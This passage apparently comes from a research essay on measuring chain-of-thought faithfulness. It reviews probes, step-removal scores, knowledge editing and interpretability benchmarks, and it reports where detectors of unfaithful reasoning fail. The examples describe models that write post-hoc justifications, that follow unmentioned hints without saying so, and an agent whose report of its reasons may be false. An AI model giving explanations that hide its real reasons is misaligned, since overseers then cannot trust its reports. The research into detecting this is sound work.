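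The 69% depends on which version of the labels is used, and in the counts Shen and colleagues published, the share was 52%. The experts also probably knew which answers were wrong, and may have judged the reasoning behind them more harshly. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* acknowledges this and repeats the analysis with a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness, getting the same result. But that label came from the same experts, so it could have the same bias.

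### A score that ranks chains backwards

The step-removal score should be high for faithful chains. To compute it, researchers delete one step at a time, record how much the probability of the model's answer changes, and average the changes. If the probability is 90% with the full chain, and 80%, 90% and 50% after the three deletions, the score is about 17 percentage points.

In 65% of the human-labelled pairs, the score was wrongly higher for the unfaithful chain. Among correct answers, faithful chains averaged 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* suggests that a model that can solve a problem can also recover from a missing step, whereas a justification built around a given answer fails without that step.

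Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models are supposed to show the opposite pattern, since the researchers treat an answer that stays the same without the chain as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. The researchers removed the whole chain instead of one step, which may explain some of the difference. Still, someone who learned from those models that a chain is faithful when the answer depends on it, and then scored ordinary chains by deleting single steps, would tend to flag the wrong chains.

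### Two artificial faults tested against human labels

In the same study, the researchers also created their own unfaithful chains in two ways. For *instructed justifications*, they gave a model a maths problem with its correct answer and told it to write convincing reasoning that led there. For *unmentioned hints*, they picked problems the model had got wrong and asked again, adding the correct answer as something the user believed but wasn't sure of. They kept a chain if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion.

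They trained probes to tell each kind of chain from the model's genuine solutions, removing the instruction or hint from the text before reading the activations. They then tested the probes on the human-labelled chains. The table gives AUROCs, and those for the human-labelled chains are averaged over all layers.

| Model and training data | Same kind of chain | Human labels, wrong answers | Human labels, correct answers |
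|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructed | 0.81 | – | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hints | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The only significant transfer was from hints to wrong answers in Llama (p = 0.017). At its best layer, the transferred probe scored 0.69, almost as high as a probe trained on the human labels (0.71). A probe given only the questions scored 0.41, so problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result.

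I wouldn't put much weight on this result yet, though. When the hints came from logic questions instead of maths problems, the transfer disappeared in Llama and was weak in Qwen (0.55, p = 0.046 before correcting for multiple tests).

The hint labels are also doubtful. Llama solved 59% of these problems on a fresh attempt without a hint, so more than half of the "hinted" answers might have been correct anyway. With only the 47 problems that Llama had failed on two further attempts, the transfer was about as strong (0.60) but no longer significant (p = 0.078).

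Results from instructed justifications did not transfer to either group of human-labelled chains. Instructed justifications should most resemble post-hoc reasoning that ends in a correct answer, but the human labels include only 26 such chains from Llama. The standard error for a sample that small is roughly 0.06, so a true AUROC of 0.65 remains possible. The study does show that a detector can do well on instructed justifications, which are easy to produce, even when there is no evidence that it works on ordinary chains.

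### From small networks to large ones

Success on a small known circuit doesn't guarantee success on a large model, as Khan and colleagues found with Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions of components.

Results may not carry over from one problem format to another, even within one model. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for sums written in digits, then measured how much those units contributed when the problem was written in words. Accuracy was near zero when they contributed little, and rose as they contributed more. The route researchers find for "36 + 59" may therefore not be the one a model uses for a word problem, especially one it gets wrong.

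A probe fitted to an artificial model would also need an adjustment such as a rotation, or new training data, before it could work on an independently trained model. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points. The copies represented similar information in differently rotated coordinates. A tool fitted to one copy's activations reconstructed another's worse than a constant guess would, until McCann rotated them to match.

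Gupta and colleagues argue in the other direction, that a method which can't find the circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The argument needs three premises:

1. The small network uses the circuit on its label.
2. The method failed because of a weakness of its own, and would have failed however carefully the researchers ran it.
3. Large models have whatever made the small network difficult.

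The first premise is mostly sound for InterpBench, although components outside the labelled circuits may contribute a little.

The second can fail. In *MIB*, swapping the values of every connection may have scored below chance on the known circuit only because the researchers used too few examples. On GPT-2, the same procedure had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits, although this error doesn't measure whether a circuit is the true one. On Qwen 2.5, it did much worse, with an error of 0.49, compared with 0.72 for random circuits.

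*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives an argument for the third premise. It shows that two-layer transformers can solve a task in so many ways that a single attention pattern or MLP block is an unreliable guide to the algorithm. A deeper network can use any of these solutions and have its extra layers pass the result on unchanged, so it has at least as many possible solutions. But this shows only what large networks could do. Training might rarely produce the solutions that are hard to interpret, and small networks may also have difficulties that large ones lack.

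### Small gradients as a test of the argument

InterpBench's unusually small gradients could be one such difficulty. Attribution patching, the gradient-based technique behind EAP, can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of a large change. Suppose a component has the value 5, and the output equals that value up to a maximum of 1. Lowering the component to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a tiny change at 5 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

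*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains why averaging the gradient along the path from one value to the other fixes this. In the example, the gradient is 0 at 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and 1 at 0.5. The average, 0.2, times the change of −5 gives the true effect of −1. This may be why EAP-IG did well on InterpBench when plain EAP did not.

Attribution patching also fails on ordinary models, so EAP's failure on InterpBench may not be due only to small gradients caused by training its networks until they made no errors. On Pythia-70m, McCann found a correlation of only 0.05 between attribution patching's estimates and the measured effects, compared with 0.98 for averaged gradients. The comparison covered only six components and eight passages of text. Averaged gradients must come close to the measured effect for mathematical reasons, so only the failure of attribution patching is informative.

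*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters and traced most of the error to the way later parts of the network respond to a change. Correcting for this in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. In *MIB*, averaging gradients cut the error on the task with names from 0.15 to 0.02 for Qwen 2.5, but made no difference for GPT-2, where the error was already 0.03. Averaging doesn't fully fix the problem, because *EAP-GP* (2025) reports that the straight path used by EAP-IG can still pass through regions where the gradient is nearly zero.

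The weakness that hurt EAP on InterpBench therefore also occurs in larger models, though its size varies and its causes may differ. Researchers could confirm this without knowing the true circuit by changing a component and comparing the actual effect with EAP's estimate. A failure on InterpBench is a good reason to run this kind of check before using a method on a large model, but it isn't enough to reject the method.

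### Editing what a model knows

Zaman and Srivastava worked with ordinary language models and changed only particular facts, as in the copies of a model that had Berlin or London as the capital of France. They used four kinds of question:

- Fact-checking questions, such as whether Rihanna is a singer. One copy has the false fact that she is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer, and both should answer "No".
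- Analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to ...". One copy can use the relation between a capital and its country. The other has false capitals and can use only the relation between a city and its country.
- Counting questions, such as how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2 for an ordinary model, and also for one that has countertops as fruits and grapes as furniture.
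- Questions that take several steps, where one fact differs between the copies but the answer stays the same.

A test's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the true explanation above the false one.

The 0.50 baseline is too high for tests that only pass or fail an explanation, because ties count as wrong. Tossing a coin for each explanation would score 0.25. One test replaces the chain of thought with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On fact-checking with Qwen 2.5 7B, it scored 0.008 when it gave only a pass or fail and 0.824 when it measured the change in probability.

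Even the 0.824 depends on the model and the editing method. On the same task, the same test scored 0.280 with Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers wrote the false facts into Qwen's weights instead of the prompt, the score fell to 0.459. They report that the two editing methods agree closely, with a correlation of 0.91 across tests on this task, but that correlation depends on two tests that scored almost zero with both methods. Without those tests, it is about −0.4.

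No test scored significantly above 0.50 on the multi-step questions, which are the closest to ordinary reasoning. In a comparison of Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the tests were not consistently more accurate on larger models.

One remaining limit is that the researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves, because the models' own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact. Another is that a model that found the supposedly true explanation more probable may still not have used the fact to answer.

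### How far to rely on artificial cases

The best reason to use artificial cases is that researchers know which computation produced the answer, so they can check a test against it. If a model used the Berlin fact, for example, a test that ranks the London explanation higher is wrong. By contrast, when the step-removal score and the human labels conflict, nobody can tell from the chains alone which is mistaken. Researchers can also make as many artificial cases as they need, whereas the human labels include only 26 unfaithful Llama chains with correct answers.

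The main objection is that a detector may learn features specific to how the tasks were constructed. Using several constructions doesn't remove this risk. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, probes trained on instructed justifications worked on unmentioned hints and vice versa (0.61 to 0.63), but those trained on instructed justifications failed on human-labeled ordinary chains of thought. The two constructions shared features that the ordinary chains lacked.

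Small choices in how a task is constructed can also matter. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A detector trained only on helpful hints could learn from a very unusual set of chains of thought.

Artificial cases are better for finding faults in a detector than for showing that it works. If a detector fails on a case where we know how the answer was produced, and no side effect of the case's construction explains the failure, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. A detector that passes still needs to be tested on ordinary chains of reasoning. For some kinds of reasoning, artificial cases are also hard to build.

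### Recall of facts

A model that answers "Portugal" when asked where Vasco da Gama came from may have recalled his nationality, or assumed that he came from the country he sailed for. Ferdinand Magellan is a better test, because he was Portuguese but sailed for Spain. Questions like this can reveal that a model guessed from the country an explorer sailed for, but a correct answer doesn't show which stored fact the model used. The model also may not write out any steps that researchers could change.

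Shen and colleagues found that inserting mistakes into a chain was much less useful for factual questions than for algebra. The test's average F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms and misses) was 52 out of 100 on algebra, where random guessing scored 25, and 41 on biology, where guessing scored 37. They explain that the mistakes often fell on steps the answer didn't depend on. Knowledge editing helps here because it gives researchers control over at least one of the facts.

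### Judgement with no correct answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma about a self-driving car. If the car continues straight, four men die, and if it swerves, four women die. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

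Neither choice is correct, but the pair of questions can still help show which rule a model follows. A model that avoids intervening should continue in both cases, while one that spares women should swerve in the second. Each model answered each question only once, so a change in its answer could also be random, and repeated runs would be needed to rule that out.

To apply the idea more widely, Mayne and colleagues had other models predict how a model would answer a similar question, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. They then calculated

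gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

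This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how models decide. It doesn't establish which computation produced the answer, because an explanation can identify the factor that matters and still be wrong about how the model used it.

### Open-ended writing

Suppose a model writes a patient leaflet about a drug, omits a rare side effect and explains that it ran out of space. A researcher can't check the leaflet against a list of predicted answers, because the same computation could produce thousands of different leaflets. But the researcher can test the explanation by giving the model twice as many words. If space was the reason, the side effect should now appear. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably false, though this test doesn't show how the model produced the rest of the leaflet.

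For structured problems, a model can translate the question into a computer program and run the program to get the answer, so the program's steps are necessarily the ones that produced it. Young points out that this doesn't work for open-ended reasoning, which can't feasibly be translated into a program.

### Long agent tasks

An AI agent speeding up a program may take 200 actions and then report that it replaced a sorting routine because measurements showed the routine was slow. It might instead have followed a comment in the code or picked the routine that was easiest to change. Deleting the comment and rerunning the agent would be a poor test of whether the comment influenced the choice, because the new run could diverge within the first few actions and never reach the same decision.

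A researcher could delete the comment, keep everything else before the decision fixed, and sample the next action many times, much as Ivanova and colleagues continued a chain of thought 50 times from one point. This tests a single decision. A task with 20 decisions and three rival routes for each has about 3.5 billion combinations of routes, and an explanation of the whole task has to be right about how the decisions fit together.

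### Routes that nobody can list

A model may correctly name the author of an anonymous passage and explain that it recognised the long sentences. A researcher can test that explanation by shortening the sentences. But the model might have relied on a pattern of punctuation and common words that no critic has described, and a researcher can't design an item to distinguish a method that nobody has thought of. *MIB* warns that the concepts a language model uses may differ from those a person would use for the same task.

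Looking inside the network can reveal such routes, as it did for addition on a circle, but that network was small and its task was simple. McCann had a harder time with a transformer of about 104,000 parameters that tracked nested brackets. A handwritten program for the task needed three attention heads and 15 neurons, while the trained network used all eight of its heads to some degree and all 256 neurons in each layer.
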